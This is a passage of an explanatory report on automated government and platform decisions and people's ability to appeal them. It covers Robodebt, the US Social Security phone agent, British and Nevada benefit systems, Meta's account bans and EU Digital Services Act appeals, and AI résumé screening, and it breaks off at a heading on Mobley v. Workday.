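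A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A better algorithm would not have fixed this, because an annual total doesn't contain the fortnightly figures that the law required.

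Both schemes are over, but people still have to contest automated findings. Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, was eligible for Medicaid, the public health coverage for people with low incomes or disabilities, but lost it in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. She spent months getting the state to reverse the error. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, report that she several times wanted to give up. They also report that such systems are now inundated with changes required by the 2025 federal tax and spending law.

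### Social Security's phone agent

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits to about 74 million people. In April 2025 it put an AI phone agent on its national 800 number. The agent asks callers what they need and answers 74 common questions. Other automated services on the line can check the status of a claim or order a replacement Medicare card. A caller can say "agent" to ask for an employee, who may answer or call back later. At busy times, there may be no employee available.

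SSA had good reason to automate simple calls. By its main measure, callers waited an average of 34 minutes in the 2024 financial year, and the agency has since lost about 15% of its permanent staff. SSA's *Social Security Administration Delivers Best Performance in History* (2026), published in June, reported that the average wait was 8 minutes and that automation was handling nearly 40% of calls.

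More callers are also reaching staff. According to figures SSA sent to Congress, the 800 number received 48.3 million calls from October 2025 to April 2026, almost exactly as many as in the same months two years earlier. Employees served 22.9 million callers, up from 16.3 million. Automation served another 13.2 million, and about 12 million calls, a quarter of the total, ended without the caller being served by either.

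At local field offices, however, employees served 11.8 million callers by phone, down from 14.7 million. Taking the two together, the number of callers served by a person rose by about 12%. This improvement is evidence against the fear that the phone agent has simply replaced human contact. But these are counts of calls answered, not problems solved, and someone who phones three times about one problem may be counted three times.

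The 8-minute figure also understates callers' waits, because SSA records a wait of zero when a caller accepts the first offer of a callback. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), a report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, found that the official average for September 2025 was 7 minutes. Callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour. SSA cancelled any callbacks that staff hadn't made by the end of the day.

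The phone agent is also not the only reason waits got shorter. It had been running for about three months when, in July 2025, SSA began moving about 1,000 field-office employees onto the 800 number each day, leaving fewer staff for the offices' own work. The official average wait then fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July.

Nobody has published how many callers wanted a person and gave up after talking to the software. SSA's phone survey found that 87% of respondents had their issue resolved on first contact, but SSA doesn't offer the survey to callers who only get automated service. Those callers can leave feedback on the website, but that doesn't help people who phoned because they couldn't use the website. SSA reviews transcripts of automated calls, so it could estimate how many callers gave up before reaching a person.

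John McGing, a former Social Security Administration employee, phoned the agency on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid being overpaid. He told KFF Health News, for *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, that the agency's phone bot kept giving stock answers to other questions and that pressing keys did nothing. He reached an employee only after the bot seemed to malfunction. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's former chief information officer, said her team had worked on such a bot under the previous administration but wanted to clean up the policy data behind it first.

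A legal-aid client in Philadelphia phoned SSA to ask whether it had processed her request to reconsider an overpayment, the first stage of an appeal. The automated phone agent told her about a railroad retirement program and domestic partnerships, her lawyers' organisation said in AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. Kristen Dama, a managing attorney at the organisation, said the software had cut off other clients when it treated their question as answered. Many have cognitive or mental health problems and need a trained person to help them explain what they want. Dama also said the phone agent had improved dramatically since its launch, so callers may now have a better experience than these 2025 accounts describe.

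Reaching an employee doesn't guarantee help either. In a June 2026 survey reported in *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), an advocate in Vermont said that clients were reaching representatives from other offices who said they could not help.

Most phone staff cannot reverse a refusal. In disability cases, the person who can is usually an administrative law judge. The Social Security Administration says the average time to process a hearing fell from 357 days to 266 between 2024 and 2026. But the number of people waiting for a hearing rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, to nearly 344,000, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (Romig and O'Connor, 2026). Over roughly the same time, the agency lost 13% of these judges. If the queue keeps growing, the shorter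 processing times are unlikely to last.

SSA is automating some decisions from start to finish. By June 2026 its software had processed more than 340,000 Medicare claims without the usual staff handling, and the agency was extending this to some retirement claims. The agency did not say in its announcement whether the software is allowed to refuse a claim or must pass doubtful ones to an employee. Michigan's experience shows why this matters more than how quickly claims are processed.

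### Letters and messages in Britain

The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to look for signs of danger in what claimants write. It receives about 25,000 letters a day that aren't on its own forms. One claimant might be reporting a new address, while another writes that she has no food and is thinking of killing herself. The department wants staff to see the second claimant's letter first.

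DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record published in November 2025, describes how software sorts scanned letters. The software converts each letter to text and removes personal details. A language model called BART then turns each of eight kinds of vulnerability, such as domestic abuse or financial hardship, into a statement and estimates whether the letter supports it. Flagged letters go on a daily list, which an analytics team checks before alerting the staff who can help. The software gives each remaining letter one of nine topic labels, such as "change of address", to help staff direct it to the right benefit team.

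The model could misclassify a letter that covers more than one subject. Suppose a woman writes to give her new address and mentions in half a sentence that she left because her husband was hitting her. If the model misses this, her letter gets the address label and joins the routine post. Staff will still handle it, since DWP kept its ordinary casework in place, but they may handle it later, and the label gives them no reason to look for anything else.

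DWP has not published how often this happens. Before deployment, developers tested the model on at least 15 invented letters per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. That is very little for a system that processes 25,000 letters a day from people who may write by hand, in distress or in poor English. Staff then checked the model's output daily and adjusted its thresholds. If they checked only the letters it had flagged, they would have found false alarms but no missed cases. To find missed cases, someone has to read a sample of the letters the model did not flag.

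DWP lists the appeal process as not applicable because the scanner doesn't affect anyone's entitlement or payments. That's partly reasonable, but The Independent reported that DWP does not tell claimants about the scanner, and a claimant who doesn't know about it can't point out that it missed her. DWP has dropped at least two other AI projects, but the 2025 record lists the scanner as in live use.

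People on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can message their case manager through an online journal. A second DWP system scans about 2 million of these messages a month for words that suggest a risk of harm and marks the urgent ones in red. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, published in October 2025, the system replaced a manual process that took more than 24 hours. Its model is a logistic regression, which adds up weights for particular words and phrases and is a much older technique than a language model.

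In 2024 the system flagged 79.7% of urgent messages (its recall), and 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent (its precision). At those rates, for every 1,000 urgent messages, it would miss 203 and flag about 4,400 others that weren't urgent. This trade-off is sensible when a false alarm takes a case manager a minute to check and a missed message could lead to a death, although busy staff may start to ignore the flags if there are too many.

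The true miss rate is probably higher than one in five. DWP trained and tested the model on messages that specialist staff had marked as urgent, but those staff had only flagged messages containing certain keywords. An urgent message without those keywords counted as non-urgent, so the model could miss it without lowering its score. Case managers still read and answer unflagged messages as usual, which limits the harm to delay as long as they keep up with their caseloads. Despite the labelling flaw, DWP can learn far more about who is missed from these figures than from anything it has published about the letter scanner.

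### Drafted appeal rulings in Nevada

Nevada uses AI after the appeal hearing. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee hears evidence from both sides and writes a ruling. The state's employment department, DETR, has paid Google to build a system that drafts the ruling.

In Nevada, unemployment appeal hearings take place by video, and software transcribes them. The system compares the transcript and documents with the state's unemployment law and earlier appeals, which it retrieves from a database, and drafts a decision. The referee checks the draft and must sign it before it takes effect. Because the referee has already heard the witnesses, the software does not keep the person appealing from reaching a human, as an automated phone agent can. The danger is that the referee leaves most of the reasoning to the software and approves a ruling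 she would not have written herself.

DETR wanted help with a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals that built up during the pandemic, when weekly unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000. Its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said that hiring more referees was not a simple answer because they need specialised legal knowledge. A hearing can last five hours, and writing up a case with many witnesses can take a day. He gave these figures in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), where he also said that the AI drafts a decision in two minutes and the referee checks it in three to five.

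The department's accounts of its results are inconsistent. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, reported that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75% and improved consistency. Stanfield said in May 2025 that the backlog was "pretty much caught up". But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that accuracy problems had delayed the tool and that DETR was still preparing to introduce it in the coming weeks. DETR had been testing it on old appeals. The 2025 results most likely describe tests or a limited trial, and the department seems to have cleared most of its backlog without routine use of the tool.

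Serious problems in testing included the system at times citing the wrong Nevada law and not gathering information from all of the appeal documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the department had fixed both faults, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected. Under the contract, 90% of the system's decisions must be correct, as judged by state workers, and DETR wants to do somewhat better. At 90%, referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000.

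Referees may not have long to check a draft. By 2026 the department expected a check to take 10 to 30 minutes, which is more realistic than Stanfield's estimate of three to five but still too short to reread the transcript of a five-hour hearing. Stanfield says referees were at the hearing and know what to look for. That should help them notice a misreported fact, but perhaps not a plausible citation of the wrong statute. People reviewing a finished draft also tend to defer to it.

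The time saved also depends on the case. Drafting and checking a ruling with the tool takes roughly 15 to 35 minutes, far less than the three hours DETR once gave as its average. The tool saves almost no time on simpler appeals, as Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, argued in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*. It could even slow down the simplest ones, which a referee can write up in 10 minutes. DETR could avoid this by using the tool only for long cases, but a missed document is hardest to spot in those.

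DETR doesn't need claimants' consent to use AI in their appeals. To its credit, it held the tool back when it wasn't accurate enough, and it abandoned a separate AI invoice project that fell short of expectations. Stanfield told Gizmodo that a committee would meet quarterly after the launch to check the system for bias and invented information. DETR does not appear to have published any of the committee's findings or the share of drafts that referees change.

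Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reports that the department was using the technology in appeals by September 2026. State senator Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and tried to speak to a person during their appeal but couldn't. Every appeal is supposed to include a hearing before a referee, so these people may have been unable to reach someone by phone or before their hearing. It isn't clear that the drafting tool was involved. Senator Dina Neal said the state had not reviewed the system's failures or counted the cases in which someone needed a human response and did not get one. She wants an audit, and lawmakers plan to take up a bill on government use of AI in the session that begins on February 1, 2027.

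## How social media platforms handle appeals by software

People who appeal an unemployment decision in Nevada get a hearing before a referee, even if software later drafts the ruling, but a user who appeals a ban from Facebook or Instagram may get only a notice that it failed, and can't tell whether anyone read the appeal. Meta, which owns both platforms, has been giving software more of the work at each stage.

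### From a report to a ban

Meta usually learns of a post when software flags it or another user reports it. Software or a human reviewer then decides whether the post breaks the rules. If it does, Meta removes it and may record a strike against the account. Strikes can lead to limits on posting and eventually to a ban, and Meta can remove an account immediately for a serious enough violation.

In February 2026, two users reported an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. A human reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rule on dangerous organisations, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta removed the picture, recorded a severe strike, limited the account's features and disabled it. The account had posted nothing else. Meta said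 it would have removed the same image from an ordinary post as a content violation, but it took a profile picture as a sign of the account's purpose.

Meta plans to leave more of these decisions to software. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies it uses for enforcement, but would switch only where AI consistently did better than its current methods. In early tests, the software caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also recognised an account takeover from signs that can each look harmless to a human reviewer: a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

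These results are plausible, but Meta gave no underlying error rates. A 60% cut could take mistakes from 10 in 100 decisions to 4, or from 10 in 10,000 to 4. The tests also measured first decisions. Appeals are a harder test because people the software wrongly banned have more reason to appeal than people it rightly banned, so its mistakes should be more common among appeals than among bans in general.

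More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, answered that the company's new tools catch 10% more violations than human staff and make fewer mistakes. He added that older tools had made all five bans The New York Times had asked about. The new software may not have made those five mistakes, but Roberts's answer doesn't explain why the appeals process failed to correct them.

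### Pressing the appeal button

A user who thinks Meta has made a mistake can usually press a button to ask for a review. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), appeals now have fewer steps and use "AI assistance for eligible cases" to speed up the decision. Meta did not say which cases are eligible, or whether the AI collects information for a reviewer or decides the appeal itself.

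The AI support assistant that Meta rolled out on both apps in March 2026 is a more general help desk. It typically replies in under five seconds. It can reset a password, show a user why Meta removed a post, explain the options for appeal and help track what happens next. Meta did not list restoring a disabled account among its functions. Most people who gave feedback reported a good experience, but that may reflect simple tasks such as password resets more than appeals.

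Hackers can exploit a chatbot that has the power to restore accounts. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, The Next Web reported. A chatbot with little power is safer, but a user with a serious problem then needs a way to reach a person.

The Canadian Press reported that Jasmine Ault, the Toronto user whose case Meta closed within minutes in September 2026, had paid for a verified account, which Meta says includes direct help from human agents. When the news agency asked about her case, Meta pointed it to a blog post about support that included the March announcement of the assistant, according to SmarterArticles.

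Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her. She hadn't posted on Facebook for years, and she found a record of suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban. If a hacker did get in, whatever the account posted may well have broken the rules, so a reviewer would need to check the login records to find out who posted it. Software that settles an appeal by checking the content again could uphold the ban against someone who didn't post it.

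Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. The Next Web reported that nothing worked until The New York Times intervened.

A slower answer doesn't show that a person was involved, either. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. Meta took a week to deny her appeal against a ban for fraud and told her she could not request another review. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, says he followed Meta's link to contest a ban and saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he hadn't submitted any. The founder of PRAZZLE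 Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, paid for verified subscriptions on both apps and spoke to a person at Meta once, but that person couldn't help her and she got no human review.

Meta says people will keep "a key role" in its most critical decisions, and gives appeals against disabled accounts as an example. This could mean that a person reads every such appeal, or that people set the software's thresholds and check a sample of its decisions. Ströbele Romero asked whether Meta guarantees human oversight of appeals, but Meta did not answer.

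Early in the pandemic, when Meta was short of reviewers, it began using software to close many reports and appeals without human review, keeping open those it considered high-risk. The Oversight Board found in its 2024 *Holocaust Denial* decision that Meta was still closing appeals under this policy in May 2023. A user had reported an Instagram post that denied the Holocaust and appealed when Meta left it up. The software closed the appeal, and the Board later ruled that Meta should have removed the post.

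Closing some appeals automatically is hard to avoid. Appealing is free, so a scam network that loses a thousand accounts can contest every ban, and if staff read all of those appeals, people like Rodney would wait longer. But if the software considers only the posts, someone whose account a scammer has stolen looks much like the scammer.

### How an image bank repeats a mistake

On Meta's platforms, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, an appeal can succeed without correcting the error that led to it. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules. Software converts each image to a digital fingerprint, compares posts with the stored fingerprints and can remove any match automatically. One reviewer's judgment then applies to every copy, including posts that are years old. This is very useful for terrorist propaganda, because reviewers don't have to keep looking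 at the same picture.

In its 2022 *Colombian Police Cartoon* decision, the Oversight Board examined the effect of a reviewer's mistake on automated removal. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the national police crest but showed officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of images that Meta's software compares with posts. In January 2022, the software matched the user's post to the bank and removed it.

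Meta also removed copies of the cartoon that other users posted. Of those users, 215 appealed and 98% of them won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. Each successful appeal restored one post, while the software went on removing others. Roughly 210 decisions showed that the cartoon didn't belong in the bank, but they didn't help users who hadn't appealed.

The Board recommended that Meta reassess any image that draws many appeals and many reversals. With a simple count of successful appeals for each image in the bank, Meta could have noticed the problem after the first ten or so, deleted the cartoon from the bank and restored every copy.

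An AI model that judges new posts can also repeat a mistake thousands of times, but Meta can't fix it by deleting a single entry. It would have to notice that the successful appeals concern similar posts, work out what the model gets wrong about them, and look for other people it has penalised for the same reason. This is more work than correcting an image bank, and there is little public evidence so far about whether Meta does it.

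### The Oversight Board and account bans

The Oversight Board mostly rules on individual posts. Its first decision on disabled accounts came on June 4, 2026. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board agreed with Meta's decision to ban an Instagram account that had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist, but raised "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts in general.

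The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, according to the digital rights group SMEX, and drew on complaints about disabled accounts that people had been sending it since 2020. Many commenters said they had been unable to appeal, had never received an explanation or could not download their content. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes the Board as saying that to many users, decisions seemed to have come "with no human oversight, even on appeals". These accounts are evidence of what banned users experienced but don't show what happened inside Meta, and people with bad experiences are the most likely to comment. The Board did conclude that Meta fails to give banned users "meaningful assistance".

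The Oversight Board recommended a dashboard where users could see their past violations and options for appeal. Meta should also tell users which rule they broke, when it imposed the penalty and what role AI played, according to *Meta's Oversight Board Says Account Bans Lack Due Process, Transparency* (2026). This information would have helped Ault, whom Meta told only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules." Meta has agreed to respond to the Board's general recommendations but does not have to follow them.

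The Board opened the Iron Guard case on December 2, 2026. The Board will consider how Meta should treat violations in a profile and how much context Meta should weigh before disabling an account. The case is unlikely to reveal much about automated appeals, because a human reviewer made the decision and the user did not appeal. Meta referred both this case and the earlier one about threats against a journalist to the Board. Both concern bans that Meta had good grounds to defend, whereas Ault complains that nobody would look at her case.

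### Appeal rights under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users appeal rights regardless of Meta's own policies. It requires a platform to give a clear and specific reason when it removes a post or suspends an account. Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. Someone who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. The smallest companies are generally exempt.

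The platform must make its complaint system easy to use and let people submit precise and properly substantiated complaints. It must handle complaints promptly and not arbitrarily, and reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must also send the person a reasoned answer and tell them that they can go to an outside body. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means".

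That wording rules out an appeal system in which software alone closes a case within minutes, but it is less clear about how much a person has to do. Suppose software recommends rejecting 500 appeals, and an employee approves the whole list with one click. Meta could say that the decisions weren't solely automated, even though nobody had examined any of the cases. Similar arguments arise over the right to human intervention in European data protection law. Ault couldn't have relied on Article 20, because she lives in Canada.

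Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. They can do this whether or not the platform's own appeal process has resolved their complaint, so Meta can't prevent it by closing an appeal. Users must pay nothing or only a nominal fee, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. Platforms must engage with the body in good faith, but its decisions don't bind them. A user who wants an enforceable order still has to go to court, which Article 21 allows at any stage.

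### The Commission's case against Meta

In October 2025, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta's appeal process broke the DSA. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, Facebook and Instagram users did not appear to be able to explain why they disagreed with a decision or provide evidence. Someone who had lost a Facebook page, for instance, could not attach a document proving it was theirs. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its appeal tools to comply with the law. A final decision against Meta could have led to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

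Meta instead offered changes, which the European Commission made legally binding on November 30, 2026 (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to add a text box where users can explain their appeal and to let them attach up to three files. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) describes these as tools for contesting the removal or demotion of a post. If Meta offers them for account bans too, a user whose account was hacked could submit the login records that show what happened.

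The announced commitments cover what users can submit but not who will review it. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year, wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence and what role automation will play. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Her concern about automation is reasonable, since software could process the explanation and the three files and close the appeal as quickly as before.

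The Commission told Ströbele Romero (*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026) that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings but has none under way on Meta's content moderation or complaint channels. It has therefore secured better appeal forms without deciding whether Meta's appeals involve enough human judgment to satisfy Article 20.

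### Outside review without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the outside bodies certified under Article 21. It asks the platform for the disputed content, and its staff then decide whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour without judging the merits.

From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible, and decided more than 10,200, according to its *Transparency Report*. Staff could examine the content in 2,907 of these cases. They overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 cases ended in default decisions.

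Adding the default decisions to the 1,714 would suggest that users won 88% of the time, but in most of those cases nobody examined what the user had posted. The 59% figure should also be read with caution, because it combines people who wanted their own post or account back with people who wanted someone else's post taken down.

| Type of dispute | Decided on the merits | Platform overturned | Default decisions |
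|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Reported posts left up | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% | roughly 5,000 |

(The last figure comes from subtracting the other default decisions from the total.)

Most of the merits decisions were about posts that platforms had left up. When people contested a removal, the centre disagreed with the platform about half the time. When they contested an account suspension, it disagreed about a third of the time, so most of the suspensions it could check were justified under the platforms' rules. These rates cover only disputes that users took to the centre and for which the platform supplied the content.

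Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent it the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, even though the user had supplied all the agreed details. Sometimes they sent the text of the user's profile instead, which was of little use. In other cases, they argued that Article 21 doesn't cover accounts suspended for repeatedly sharing content that may have broken the rules. The centre says that argument is wrong.

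A default decision favours the user but may change nothing, because Meta doesn't have to restore the account. The centre says platforms still don't consistently report whether they have followed its decisions, and it gets messages from frustrated users every week. Its decisions took 65 days on average, so a person could wait two months for one and still not get their account back or an explanation.

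The outside route also excludes some of the people who most need a careful review. The centre can't take disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. Rodney's case involved hacking and an allegation of child exploitation, so it would probably have been ineligible even if she had lived in the EU.

### How TikTok and YouTube compare

In decisions on the merits, the centre overturned 49% of TikTok's removals (41 of 83), a rate similar to Facebook's 55% and Instagram's 47%. TikTok was better than Meta at supplying evidence about suspended accounts, but still poor at it. The centre decided 56 TikTok suspensions on the merits. TikTok accounted for at most about 900 eligible suspension disputes, the total that didn't involve Facebook or Instagram, so the centre decided at least 6% of TikTok's on the merits, compared with at most about 2% of Meta's.

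When TikTok did cooperate, the process worked as intended. In March 2025, a user in Romania contested a suspension for hate speech. TikTok sent the post to the centre in May. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended restoring it and removing the strike. TikTok told the centre that it had done both.

YouTube regularly publishes figures on appeals against its video removals, and those from 2020 show how appeals can reveal a problem with automation. When the pandemic kept reviewers at home, YouTube let software remove more videos without a human check. It removed about 11.4 million videos from April to June, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. It reversed 50% of appealed removals, up from 25%. YouTube had expected more mistakes and assigned extra resources to appeals. But uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, so most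 of the software's decisions still went unreviewed.

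## How employers screen applicants before a person reads

Most rejected job applicants have nowhere to appeal, unlike YouTube users, who can appeal when the company removes a video. No employer owes an applicant a job in the way that an insurer owes members the care their plans cover. Employers rarely explain a rejection, and few will reconsider one on request. Colorado, California and New York City have their own rules on automated hiring tools, but most American applicants depend on general laws such as those against discrimination.

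The first screen in hiring determines which applications reach a person. If software wrongly sets an application aside at this stage, there is usually no later review in which a person might notice the mistake.

Wrongful refusals are also harder to identify in hiring, because an employer with 100 capable applicants for one job has to turn down 99 of them. The clearest cases are those in which software misreads an application, marks someone down for something irrelevant to the job, or disadvantages a group that the law protects. Employers seldom discover these cases because they learn how the people they hired turned out but almost nothing about the rest.

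### From the form to the shortlist

An online application can go through several automated steps, though few employers use all of them. Knockout questions often come first. A hospital might ask whether applicants have a nursing licence and automatically reject everyone who answers no. This is the easiest step to defend, since the employer wrote the rule and the applicant can see the question. But if the rule requires five years' experience, someone with four years and eleven months will also be rejected without a chance to explain.

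Software may then score the résumé. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, offers employers a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts the skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Eightfold AI, a California company whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. According to Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), which quotes Eightfold's technical posts, the score reflects the applicant's skills, career progression, past employers and similarity to people who have done well in the job. Eightfold trained the model on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, so the score depends partly on whom employers chose before.

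The employer can sort applicants by score and invite some to an automated interview, in which software asks the questions by phone or video. JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* cites a LinkedIn survey in which 66% of recruiters said they planned to use AI for more of these early interviews in 2026. Finally, a recruiter draws up a shortlist from the applications she has read.

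### When the recruiter reads only 50

The recruiter in the earlier example reads only the first 50 of 1,000 ranked applications. If 100 of the applicants could do the job well, 50 picked at random would include about five of them on average. A good ranking might put 30 of them in the top 50. This would benefit those 30 applicants and give the employer six times as many strong candidates to choose from.

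The other 70 capable applicants are rejected without anyone reading their applications. Even a perfect ranking would leave 50 capable applicants unread, because the recruiter reads only 50 applications.

If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications, a slightly lower score could move an applicant from 45th place to 55th, and the application would go unread. Coarse scores add an element of chance. Eightfold's scale has only 11 possible values, so 140 of the 1,000 applicants might share the top two scores. The recruiter would then leave 90 of those 140 applications unread, and something like the date of application might determine which ones.

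### What happens when language models score résumés

Researchers can test a scoring model for bias by giving it the same résumé under different names. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five widely used models on about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names signalling sex and race. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that these gaps could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. If a one-point gap applied where only 5% of applicants reach a recruiter, it would reduce an applicant's chance of reaching one by a fifth.

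An earlier audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), found a different pattern for women. It tested models that rank documents by how closely they resemble a job description, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. White-associated names did significantly better in 85% of the comparisons by race, while women's names did better in only 11% of those by sex. Both audits found that Black men fared badly, but the different results for women mean an employer can't assume that one model's results apply to another. Both tested models that are now about two years old, outside any real employer's hiring system.

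Language models also seem to favour their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had several models produce alternative versions of human-written résumés, then had each model compare the versions. The models consistently preferred their own versions to the human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. For example, if an applicant who wrote their own résumé had a 10% chance, one who used the employer's model would have a 12.3% to 16% chance.

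That advantage is unrelated to the job, and an applicant can't deliberately get it without knowing which model the employer uses. It may be fairly easy to reduce. Xu and colleagues cut the bias by more than half with simple measures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own text. But an employer would have to know about the problem to try them, and an ordinary shortlist wouldn't reveal it.

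### An AI interviewer and a human decision

The best evidence that automation can help applicants comes from *Voice AI in Firms*, a 2025 field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel. A recruitment firm was filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters then assessed the interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

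With AI interviews, job offers rose by 12%, from 8.7% of applicants to 9.7%, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results. The number of applicants who started work rose by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days rose by 17%. These similar increases suggest that the additional hires stayed about as often as the others, so the recruiters probably hadn't simply lowered their standards. Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly, and 78% of those offered a choice picked the AI.

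The transcripts suggest one reason is that the AI interviews gave recruiters more information relevant to the hiring decision. The software also didn't act as a gate in this experiment, because it collected evidence and left the judgment to recruiters who could act on it. If the firm had let the AI score the interviews and passed only the top tenth to recruiters, the same voice agent could have kept most applicants from human review.

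About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected about 7% of the AI interviews. An employer that copies this design would need another way to hear from these applicants. The results also come from high-volume, entry-level hiring, where structured questions probably work better than they would for a senior post. Still, this large randomised experiment with real jobs at stake is much stronger evidence than a simulation with invented applicants.

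### One model, many employers

If one employer's software misjudges an applicant, they can apply elsewhere. This is applicants' main protection when they can't appeal, and it weakens if other employers use the same software.

Suppose 10,000 capable people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's screen wrongly refuses 20% of them. If the screens make mistakes independently, only about three people will be refused by all five (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If all five employers use one model that judges each person the same way every time, 2,000 people will be refused everywhere. Both cases produce 10,000 wrongful refusals, but independent screens spread them over about 6,700 people, while the shared model concentrates them on 2,000.

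An audit of any one employer would find the same 20% error rate under either arrangement. An auditor has to follow applicants across employers to find the people whom every employer refuses.

Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2023) examined competing commercial systems for tasks such as recognising speech and images. All the systems failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. The study didn't cover hiring, but suppliers of hiring software may also build on similar data or the same language model.

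Employers can also be worse off when they all use the same screening algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled firms that choose between a shared algorithm and their own separate assessments of the same candidates. Each firm may prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate than the firm's own assessment. But when every firm uses it, they all overlook the same good candidates, and the overall quality of hiring can fall.

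Real hiring lies between the two extremes in the example. A score usually depends on the job as well as the person, and employers configure the software differently. One advantage of a shared model over a hundred separate ones is that its supplier can correct a known fault for every employer at once.

### Mobley v. Workday

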